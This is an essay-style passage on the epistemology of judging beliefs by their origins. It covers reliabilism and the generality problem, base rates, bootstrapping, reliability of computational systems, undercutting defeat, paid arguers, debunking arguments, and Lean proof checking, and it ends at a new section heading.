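Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must select types by a general principle instead of case by case, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and make justification depend on reliability. A theory that used the type "belief based on adequate evidence" would break the last condition, because the adequacy of the evidence would decide whether a belief was justified. The pupil could cheat in a similar way by describing his method as "crossing out shared digits where this works". Conee and Feldman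 look for a solution in common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

James Beebe proposed in 2004 to start with all the cases in which someone follows the same procedure, then narrow them to the broadest group that contains the case in question and cannot be divided into parts with different success rates. For the cancelling rule, this divides the 360 fractions into four where the rule works and 356 where it doesn't. The pupil's process is then perfectly reliable for 16/64 and perfectly unreliable for 13/34, so calling it reliable only means that the answer is right. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson generalized this objection in 2013, arguing that Beebe's proposal either fails to pick out a single type of process or counts a process as reliable exactly when its conclusion is true.

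Olsson prefers to rely on how people ordinarily describe a process, and this has some experimental support. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they tended to choose the same verb to describe how each character did it. Most people would probably say that the pupil crossed out the shared digit, which gives a sensible success rate of four in 360. But agreement on a description doesn't guarantee that its success rate is the best guide to the case at hand.

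Goldman argued that an observer may not need a precise description. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can conclude that she has a reliable technique without being able to say what it is. This inference works if her future shots resemble the ones the observer saw. A teacher whose worksheet contained only the four lucky fractions could wrongly conclude by the same reasoning that the pupil had a reliable way of reducing fractions.

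Michael Bishop points out that the generality problem arises for any theory on which people can support a belief by knowing that they formed it reliably. Klement's argument from a reliable process therefore faces it too, even if reliabilism is false. A reasonable policy is to use the most specific description for which there are enough checked cases, and to drop it when new information shows that the case is unusual. In Klement's example, most men in business suits who walk into a convenience store buy something, but that figure is a poor guide to what a man in a business suit will do if he is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol.

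### When true claims are rare

Even with the process settled, a success rate can mislead. Suppose a screening process accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, and someone uses it on a collection in which only 1 per cent of the claims are true. Bayes' formula gives the probability that a claim is true (T) once the process has accepted it (A):

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)]

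= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

In a collection of 10,000 claims, 100 are true. The process accepts 95 of the true claims and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 95 of the 590 accepted claims, about 16 per cent, are true. Acceptance is evidence for a claim because it raises the probability that the claim is true from 1 per cent to 16, but it does not make the claim probable. If 5 per cent of the collection were true, an accepted claim would have an even chance of being true, and if half were true, the chance would be 95 per cent.

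The process judges 95 per cent of the 10,000 claims correctly, and its rejections are almost always correct (9,405 out of 9,410). But someone who believes whatever it accepts will form about five false beliefs for every true one. Klement's argument requires most of the *resulting beliefs* to be true, so the process does not count as reliable in this setting.

A reliability figure applies only to a stated range of cases with a given proportion of true claims. It also depends on how difficult the cases are. Language models, for example, produce fewer valid chains of thought on harder problems. The date matters too, because reliability can change over time. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so we must decide which period to count when assessing someone who believes a forecast.

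### When a process vouches for itself

To find a success rate, someone has to compare the results of the process with the truth. Jonathan Vogel described a way of going wrong here in 2000, which Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out step by step. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works, though in fact it does. She looks at it and reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
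2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.

After repeating this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This way of reasoning is called *bootstrapping*. Each step seems to use a reliable process: her eyesight, a working gauge, deduction or generalising from many cases. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, but she has never compared the gauge with anything else, such as a dipstick.

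Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version in which someone tests his own colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and then that his eyes were right. Cohen objects that the man knew before he started that every card would lead him to conclude his eyes were right. The test cannot confirm that his colour vision is reliable, because it could not have shown otherwise.

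Bayes' formula gives the same result. Roxanne takes the contents of the tank from the gauge, so her record of matches will be perfect whether the gauge is good or broken, and it doesn't change the probability that the gauge is reliable. Suppose she uses a dipstick instead, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the gauge is always right or that it is right only half the time at random. Ten matches in a row then raise the probability that it is always right to 99.9 per cent, because a random gauge would match ten times running only once in 1,024 attempts.

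Cohen allows that the card test provides a little evidence, because colours that kept changing would have been a warning sign. But a person to whom red things always look green would pass it.

Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. Vogel proposes that nobody can use a rule to justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen asks why someone could then still use the rule to establish that it has a perfect record. Jonathan Weisberg proposes that if premises do not support a conclusion by themselves, an intermediate step inferred from them cannot add the missing support. Cohen replies that this would let someone believe that a card looks red and that it is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real colour, which plainly follows from the other two beliefs.

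Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, since people can apply it to bad gauges as well as good ones. This argument depends on classifying Roxanne's reasoning as "bootstrapping" rather than "reading a good gauge", so it requires a solution to the generality problem. Briesen accepts this and says that reliabilists need such a solution anyway.

Cohen points out that the problem affects every theory that lets people trust a source without first having a reason to think it reliable. James van Cleve has argued that rejecting all such theories leads to widespread scepticism. Anyone who needs evidence for a particular linking premise can usually avoid the dispute by finding an independent check. An independent check on perception as a whole is much harder to find, because even using a dipstick requires trusting one's eyes and hands.

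### Reliability instead of transparency in computer programs

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that matters to justifying its results. Many computer programs are opaque to everyone because they carry out far more steps than anyone could examine. One response is to reveal as much of a program's inner workings as possible. Juan Durán, in *Beyond Transparency* (2026), describes the resulting view of justification, in which a person may believe an output if she is shown the path through the program that led to it and has reason to think that this account is faithful.

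Durán's alternative is *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time.

He contrasts the two views using a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from features such as the distance between their eyes. About 1,120 of the photos showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán interprets as being right about 95 per cent of the time. (Strictly, the measure is the chance that the program gives a random photo from one group a higher score than a random photo from the other.)

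Even a perfectly faithful account of how the network got from a photo to the label "criminal" would not show that the person had committed a crime. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), a preprint of the same chapter, calls it circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it.

The charge of circularity fits the face classifier better than it fits Durán's example of BenevolentAI, a program that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The program displays a graph connecting the drug with proteins that affect how the virus enters cells. Biologists can test those connections without trusting the program. When they do, they are assessing the graph as an argument, and its value does not depend on whether the program actually used those connections to reach its suggestion.

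Durán judges reliability by what he calls *reliability indicators*. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates. Others concern how well the program implements scientific concepts and theories, or whether it has survived clinical trials, replication and debate. He considers the face classifier unreliable despite its good technical score, because it contains no theory of crime and no scientific debate followed its findings.

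This verdict seems odd for a theory that defines reliability by the proportion of true outputs. The preprint's answer is that reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record. Base rates show why the range matters. About 39 per cent of the photos showed convicted or wanted people. If the program were right about 95 per cent of these people and 95 per cent of the others, more than 92 per cent of those it flagged in that collection would be convicted or wanted. In a population where only 1 per cent are, about 16 per cent of those flagged would be, even if the program were just as accurate on new faces. But if a program with no theory behind it kept producing mostly true outputs wherever people used it, it would be reliable by Durán's own definition, since the indicators are only evidence of the success rate that defines reliability.

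### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that a high success rate is not enough if the rare errors are egregious. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket. About 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. The guidance software had tried to convert a velocity value that was too large for the new format, which holds whole numbers only up to 32,767. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. One failure hardly changes the software's success rate, but it would have been foolish to launch another Ariane 5 with the same software.

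Part of Humphreys' objection is about how much harm mistakes do. Suppose a program is right 9,999 times in 10,000, and each right answer saves an hour while each wrong one loses 20,000. On average, relying on it loses more time than it saves, although its next answer is still 99.99 per cent likely to be true. A serious error can also reveal a whole group of cases in which a program fails, and this does lower the probability that the next answer in that group is true. This happened with Ariane 5, because the software was reliable for Ariane 4's flight path but unreliable for the new one.

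Durán's reply is that the right response depends on the cause of the error:

- A random fault may just be bad luck. If the same serious error recurs when someone runs the program again independently, it is probably systematic.
- Conditions may have changed, as when people wear masks in front of a program designed for uncovered faces. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
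- The evidence of reliability may have been of the wrong kind, as with the face classifier. Users should replace it when better evidence becomes available.
- An important check may have been missing. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on doctors and scientists to scrutinise such outputs and overrule them.

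He admits that these conditions probably do not cover every case, and that it is not always possible to rerun a program under similar conditions, as with a rocket launch. Most of them also help only after somebody has noticed the error. Before that, a doctor looking at the woman's score can rely on little besides the program's general record. But Durán is right that no theory of knowledge can rule out all serious errors. An argument from reliability shows only that a conclusion is probable, so a rare mistake does not refute it.

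### The person reading the output

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that the process being assessed should include the person who reads the output. Suppose a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

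By Bayes' formula, the acceptance rates in the experiment by Palod and colleagues imply that only about 58 per cent of the answers accepted by readers of the full chain of thought were right. If those readers had accepted every answer, 50 per cent would have been right.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when more is at stake, and that false alarms and missed cases may need separate limits. One of their examples is a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers, where a mistake could be deadly. Other philosophers hold that the stakes affect only what people should do, not how well supported their beliefs are. This second view seems simpler when the question is whether a conclusion is true. The probability that a room is free of radiation does not fall because an officer is about to enter it, but she needs a higher probability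 before she goes in.

Most users cannot assess reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions to certify systems together with their users' training. Certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect. Reliabilists therefore still need some transparency, because knowing how a system works helps testers decide which cases to try. A tester who knows that a rocket's software cannot store a number above 32,767 knows to check whether the new rocket will produce a larger one.

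## What the origin of a belief can count against it

Suppose Dev asks a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, whether the museum is open. The ball comes up "yes" and he believes it. Anyone who learns this knows not to rely on Dev's belief, but has not learned that the museum is closed. As Klement points out, even an eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. Discovering that a belief came from a random process may show that the belief is unjustified, but is not evidence that it is false.

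Arguing against a belief from its origin is therefore harder than arguing for one. Klement describes two good arguments from origin to falsity, which parallel his arguments from causes and from reliable processes. In the first, the fact that makes a belief false also helps to cause it. He imagines mirrors set up around a mat so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it. In the second, a belief is probably false because it comes from an *anti-reliable* process, one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed prediction. He thinks people can rarely make either argument plausibly, because human senses and habits of thought seldom work this way.

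If the parents are usually right, a teenager's belief is evidence against what he believes. But the astrologer's prediction is very detailed, and it would be likely to be false whoever made it, because so many details have to come true. If it had one chance in a thousand of being true before the astrologer made it, it still does afterwards. A process gives evidence against a conclusion only if it produces that conclusion more often when the conclusion is false than when it is true. Dev is probably wrong, but only because the museum is closed five days a week. The eight-ball comes up "yes" equally often on open and closed days, so its answer leaves the chance that the museum is open at two in seven.

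### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished between attacking a conclusion and attacking someone's reason for it. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, illustrates this with a Buzzfeed report that a public official got someone to lie under oath. If two major newspapers independently report that the official did not, their reports *rebut* the conclusion, because they are reasons to think it false. If a reader instead learns that Buzzfeed relied entirely on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the story, this *undercuts* the reader's reason, because it weakens the connection between the report and the conclusion, but it is no reason to think the official innocent.

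If P is someone's reason to believe Q, Pollock defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that Q is false, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt or deny that P would not be true unless Q were true. His usual example, found in *Justification and Defeat*, is an object that looks red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts the reason to think it is red, since a white object would look red too. But red objects also look red in red light, so the lights are not evidence that the object is another colour.

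An unreliable origin normally undercuts a belief, and a process that favours falsehoods also rebuts it. How much undercutting damages a belief depends on what other reasons support it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* calls Kekulé's dream of a snake biting its own tail evidence neither for nor against the benzene ring. If someone believed in the ring only because Kekulé had dreamt of it, pointing out that dreams are a poor guide to molecules would leave them with no reason for the belief, but it would not support any rival structure. Once tests had given chemists separate reasons, the same remark no longer undercut anything they relied on. A critic of the ring would then have to find fault with the tests, and the history of the tests would matter if, for example, a sample had been contaminated.

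A critic who wants to undercut a belief by its origin needs to know what that origin was. McGrath adapts an example from Scott Sturgeon, in which a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste alone but actually judges it by smell alone. After she decides that a batch is fine, someone misleads her into thinking that she is hallucinating smells. On Pollock's definition, this undercuts her reason. Sturgeon disagrees, because the taster doesn't think her verdict depends on smell. He concludes that undercutting depends on what people believe about the sources of their beliefs. McGrath replies that defeat that depends on such beliefs is of a different kind, in which someone has reason to think her belief has an unreliable basis, whether or not that is its real basis. He defends Pollock's account for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, but agrees with Sturgeon that it has problems with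 beliefs that rest directly on experience.

Whoever is right about the taster, her mistake matters to her employer. If she were hallucinating smells, an employer who knew this would ignore her verdict, but one who trusted her account of how she reached it would sell the milk.

### The paid arguer

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) is about someone who settles on a conclusion before collecting the evidence. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Some signs give imperfect evidence of which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds. The owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Above it he then lists the signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

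Yudkowsky argues that nothing the arguer writes above the conclusion can make it a better guide to where the diamond is. The conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, though that could be connected to the diamond's location, for instance if owners with a stronger case bid higher. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes before estimating a probability. Her estimate would have been different if the signs had been different.

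A buyer who hears the arguer also hears about real signs, though, and has to decide what they are worth. Suppose each sign points to the box with the diamond with probability 0.6 and to the other box with probability 0.4, independently of the other signs. A sign that points to B then favours B by 3 to 2. If an impartial inquirer picks three signs in advance and finds that all three point to B, even odds become

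(3/2)³ = 27/8,

so the probability that the diamond is in B is 27/35, or about 77 per cent. The arguer can truthfully report the same three signs. But if he would have found three such signs for B wherever the diamond was, his report is equally likely in either case, and the odds stay even.

We therefore have to judge the arguer's report by how many signs he could choose from. The table assumes that he reports exactly three signs for B whenever he can find that many.

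| Signs available | Chance of finding three for B if the diamond is in B | Chance if it is in A | Probability of B after his report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50.1% |

When only three signs are available, the arguer's report is as strong as the inquirer's as evidence, even though the arguer is paid. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing argument is usually harder to make for a false claim, so making one is some evidence for the claim. Failing to make one is evidence against it. If the buyer knows that there were five signs and the arguer cannot produce three, the probability of B falls to 32 per cent.

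Selection can even reverse what a true report supports. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips in advance, the probability that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or 89 per cent. If his rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17, or 6 per cent.

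A buyer who cannot inspect the boxes can also listen to an arguer for the other side. Suppose 12 of 20 signs point to B and 8 to A, and each owner's arguer lists every sign in his client's favour. Neither arguer is impartial, but together they report all 20 signs, so the buyer can put the probability of B at about 84 per cent.

### Starting from a conclusion

*Against the Bottom Line*, a post by the user gRR on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can argue without a conclusion already in mind. In gRR's account, a conclusion first comes by intuition, through a process that introspection usually can't reach. gRR then looks for reasons that support it, and finally checks the argument and changes or discards the defective parts. The danger is in the checking, because people stop too early when they like the result, or look for better arguments for their own conclusion but not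 for the alternatives.

A commenter replied that a conclusion which the check can still overturn is not yet a bottom line. Its reliability depends on the whole procedure, including the check. Suppose someone's first guesses are right half the time, and her checks reject 80 per cent of the wrong guesses and 10 per cent of the right ones. About 82 per cent of the conclusions she keeps will be true, even though she wrote each one down before looking for reasons. If her checks rejected nothing, the figure would be 50 per cent.

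gRR said this made sense but complained that it departs from the literal meaning of Yudkowsky's essay. It does fit his contrast between the arguer and the inquirer, which turns on whether different evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Another commenter described settling a hard decision by picking one option almost at random and defending it for hours against imagined critics. It proved too difficult to defend, so the commenter tried the other option, found it easier to defend and chose that.

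The order of events in an account therefore doesn't reliably show whether the reasons affected the conclusion. Researchers face the same problem with language models, and test whether the text a model writes before its answer influenced that answer or only justified one it had already reached.

### Debunking arguments

A *debunking argument* challenges a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* sets out a common form:

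1. The process that led us to believe X would have done so whether or not X is true.
2. If we learn this about a belief, we should abandon it.
3. So we should abandon our belief in X.

In the example, a virus makes people believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. An infected person would believe this whether or not it was true, so the belief is no more evidence of danger than the report of an arguer who would have found his three signs anyway. But the second premise is too strong for people who have other reasons for the belief. Someone who catches the virus and then reads sound medical studies of sunlight is in the same position as the chemists who tested the benzene ring.

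Debunking works best against people who treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. Some moral philosophers, for example, might argue that people share certain moral intuitions because those intuitions are true. Klement says that a critic can fairly answer that upbringing or evolution explains the intuitions better. This answer would defeat the argument without showing that the intuitions are wrong. Klement claims only that offering such explanations is not a fallacy, not that they succeed.

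A more personal kind of debunking begins "you just believe that because...". The philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote about bootstrapping) chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true by meaning alone (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

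Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, says he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This both explains and supports his belief, whereas "because I went to Oxford" only explains Cohen's. But White doubts that discovering such an influence is a threat in itself. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) presents him as arguing that the discovery's sceptical force comes from something else, such as disagreement. He considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any such students would reject the distinction. White accepts that this would still undermine Cohen's belief, but argues that the plausible explanations of why they would reject it, such as the influence of professors on their students, also involve disagreement.

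Vavova replies that the worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out would have reason to doubt it. She thinks the real concern is that the belief may not have been formed reliably. In her main example, a volunteer watches a short video, reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that half the participants saw subliminal cues in the video that primed them to read the data this way, and that everyone in that half found the data compelling.

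The volunteer can't reassure herself that the data were compelling and that she was lucky not to be primed, because her judgement of the data is what is in doubt. Vavova puts the chance that she was primed at about 50 per cent. The chance is higher if some of the unprimed volunteers were unconvinced. If only half of the unprimed volunteers were convinced, two thirds of the convinced volunteers had been primed.

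Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it, and being mistaken includes being unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. The possibility of error is not enough, so the principle doesn't undermine every belief that owes something to upbringing. The experimenter, for example, might have been primed too, but has no particular reason to think so.

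Cohen plausibly has such a reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, yet if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of them was leading its students to the wrong view. White is right that Cohen would not have noticed this without the disagreement. But the brainwashing example shows that disagreement is only one way of discovering that a belief's origin is unreliable.

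### When a reader can ignore the history

Cohen's education matters because philosophers who know the same arguments weigh them differently. If he had a proof from premises both sides accepted, a Harvard philosopher could check it without knowing where he had studied.

The same goes for the paid arguer. Suppose he drops his three signs and argues that exactly one box contains a diamond and box A is empty, so the diamond is in B. If the buyer knows the first premise and can open box A to confirm the second, she has a proof, and his fee is irrelevant. When he relied on the signs, hearing what he left out could bring her confidence in B from 77 per cent back down to 50. But as Klement notes, adding premises never makes a valid deductive argument invalid, so nothing he omitted could invalidate this one. And if the diamond was in A, he could not have found a sound argument for B, however long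 he searched. One commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* similarly noted that a mathematical proof is no less correct because its author set out to prove the theorem.

If box A stays sealed and the arguer only says that he has looked inside, the buyer has to consider whether he is honest. Fallacy Files distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little trust, but his arguments may still be valid and even sound. So the source of a premise can matter even when the source of the reasoning does not. For instance, a reader of a drug trial can check the arithmetic but has to take someone's word that the patients existed.

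Accepting a proof can also depend on testimony. A buyer who cannot follow a long proof has to rely on someone else's judgement that it is correct, so it matters who checked it and whether the owner of box B was paying them.

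## Checking the reported steps as an argument

A reader who can follow an argument can use a different linking premise, that the reported steps contain a sound argument.

Ana reports that she thought the museum opens every Saturday, remembered that it was Saturday, and concluded that the museum was open. To check this as an argument, her listener leaves out the thinking, remembering and concluding and keeps three sentences: the museum opens every Saturday, today is Saturday, so the museum is open today. He can check the premises against a leaflet and a calendar, and the inference by asking whether the museum could be closed today if both premises were true. These checks don't involve Ana, and they would give the same result if he had found the three sentences in a phrase book.

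### When an argument replaces its author

In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Arthur hears one surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. He gives Barry's statement a 90 per cent chance of being true and Charles's 10 per cent. Each then presents a full technical case. If the cases are equally good, Arthur understands both, and the references check out, he should now give Barry's statement at most a minor advantage.

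Yudkowsky explains this with a pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night makes no difference, because the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler *screens off* the night:

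P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

An expert's belief is evidence for a claim in a similarly indirect way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe it. Someone who already has the argument learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. If the reader knows that the argument is sound, the equation also holds when any other fact about the conclusion's history replaces the expert's belief. The conclusion then has a probability of 1, and no true report about who thought of it, or how, can change that.

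The equation can fail for weaker arguments, as it did with the paid arguer, who might have left out signs that pointed to the other box. Yudkowsky therefore requires speakers to give everything they took into account. He admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because experts are more likely to know of any counterevidence and some steps are hard to judge without thirty years of experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But he holds that "algebra trumps authority", and he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

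Finding no mistake in an argument also falls short of knowing that it is sound. Suppose a reader passes every sound argument and some flawed ones. The table gives the probability that an argument she has passed is sound, for a careful author whose arguments are sound 95 per cent of the time and a careless author whose arguments are sound half the time.

| Flawed arguments she misses | Careful author | Careless author |
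|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The better a reader can check an argument, the less the author's record matters. But people can overestimate how well they check. One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* points out that a single flaw can ruin an argument, that a partial check may miss it, and that popular cranks often beat experts in front of audiences who wrongly think they can follow the argument. Another suggests that so many observations bear on global warming that people who try to check them themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

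### False premises, gaps and long chains

Finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. In 2019 the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out a certain class of enormous speed-ups by quantum computers. The attempted proof turned out to be fallacious, but *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI proved the conjecture in 2026.

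Nearly all arguments outside formal logic also leave out steps, and the reader has to decide whether she could fill them in. Trying to fill them in often reveals a false premise. Ben's "the car park is full, so the museum is open" becomes valid if he adds that the museum is open whenever the car park is full, but that isn't true on market days.

Long arguments have a further problem, because small risks accumulate. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

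0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an author has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 500 steps of an argument right is less than 1 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all the steps right in a 100-step argument, the author would need to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time at each step. A second reader could raise the accuracy to that level by finding nine in ten of the original errors and having them corrected.

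The 37 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent, but mistakes often come in clusters, since someone who misunderstands a definition may get every step that uses it wrong. If 1 per cent of steps are wrong, the share of 100-step arguments that are flawless could be anywhere from zero, if each argument contains exactly one error, to 99 per cent, if all the errors fall in 1 per cent of the arguments. The 37 per cent is also not the chance that the conclusion is true, since a bad step can lead to a right answer, as the pupil's did. Researchers have measured how often this happens with language models.

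### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

It might seem that an author could close every gap by writing everything down, including the rules of inference. Lewis Carroll showed why this never finishes in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). His Tortoise considers a step from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
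- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because he has not yet accepted D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. He willingly accepts D too, but then needs a further premise of the same kind, E. Months later Achilles is still writing down premises, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

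Ben's argument needed another premise because the car park can be full while the museum is closed. But A and B cannot be true while Z is false, so the Tortoise's argument is already valid without C. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and Achilles can't fix that by adding sentences, because the Tortoise would have to draw a conclusion from those too, and at some point a person or a machine has to apply a rule instead of writing it down.

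A list of everything Ana accepted would therefore not be enough for her listener. He has to see for himself that the museum must be open if her premises are true. If he can't, hearing that Ana also accepted this inference won't help him.

### Reporting one's real reasons

Most beliefs do not come with a proof, and people who write about them often look for supporting evidence only after forming them. In *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021), John Wentworth, who writes on LessWrong, advises writers to describe accurately what led them to a belief instead of trying to justify it. One of his examples is a person who shakes a box, listens for a meow, looks for air holes and concludes that there is a cat inside. She might be right by luck, but if she reports what she did, other people can copy the good parts of her method and criticise the bad ones.

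Wentworth's other example shows how readers can use an honest account of a theory's origin to judge how much to believe it. He noticed that the biggest premodern empires mostly peaked at around 60 to 80 million people. He then looked for anything remarkable that happened when the United States reached that size, and found that the 1890 census took so much work that officials had to automate the counting. This suggested to him that premodern empires may have stopped growing when they could no longer process enough information. If he had predicted the census problem before looking, finding it would have been impressive confirmation. Because the census gave him the idea, he thinks the theory deserves little confidence.

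Suppose 20 kinds of event could each have suggested some theory of this sort, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening at about the right time by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an event he had named in advance. An article that gave only the population figures and the census would read the same in both cases, so readers need to know how he arrived at the theory to tell which figure applies.

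An honest report also shows critics which reasons are worth attacking. If Ben says he relied on the car park, a friend who knows about the market can change his mind. If he cites the opening hours instead because they sound more convincing, she may waste her time checking them.

One reader objected that an exact causal history can leave out the real reasons. Someone who has studied a field for years may have an experience and draw a conclusion from it that a newcomer would not. "This happened to me, so I believe it" would be accurate, but it omits the training that made the experience informative. Adding "and I have studied psychology" gives the newcomer nothing she can assess. The reader's solution is to translate his intuition into terms his audience knows, for instance by finding a parallel in machine learning for an idea from psychology. Sometimes the attempt shows him that his belief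 was wrong. Wentworth agreed that this is the hardest kind of case for his advice, and thought it especially valuable to make such intuitions clear to others.

The parallel with machine learning did not originally convince this reader, so it is not a faithful account of how he reached his belief. It may still be more useful to his audience than a faithful account, because they can check the parallel for themselves.

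### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians can write some arguments so completely that a computer can check them. One program for doing this is Lean, which its creators started developing in 2013. Its creator, de Moura (2025), introduces it with the definition of an odd number. A definition of this kind and a first theorem might look like this:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

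theorem five_is_odd : IsOdd 5 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1. The second line states that 5 is odd and gives as proof that the two sides are equal when *k* is 2. Lean works out 2 × 2 + 1, gets 5 and accepts the proof. If the proof used 3 instead of 2, Lean would get 7 and report an error.

In longer proofs, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows one of its rules. Each step can use only the axioms, definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. The rules are instructions that the kernel carries out, so when it has a proof of A and a proof of "if A, then B", it accepts B without the extra premises that Achilles kept adding.

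Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human authors skip obvious steps, but Lean requires every one. Formal proofs can therefore be very long, and a human reader's small risk of error at each line would add up. A reader with an independent 99.99 per cent chance of being right about each line would have less than one chance in a thousand of being right about all 73,000 lines of a proof. Lean's kernel applies the same few rules at every line, so its reliability does not fall in this way as the proof gets longer.

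### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

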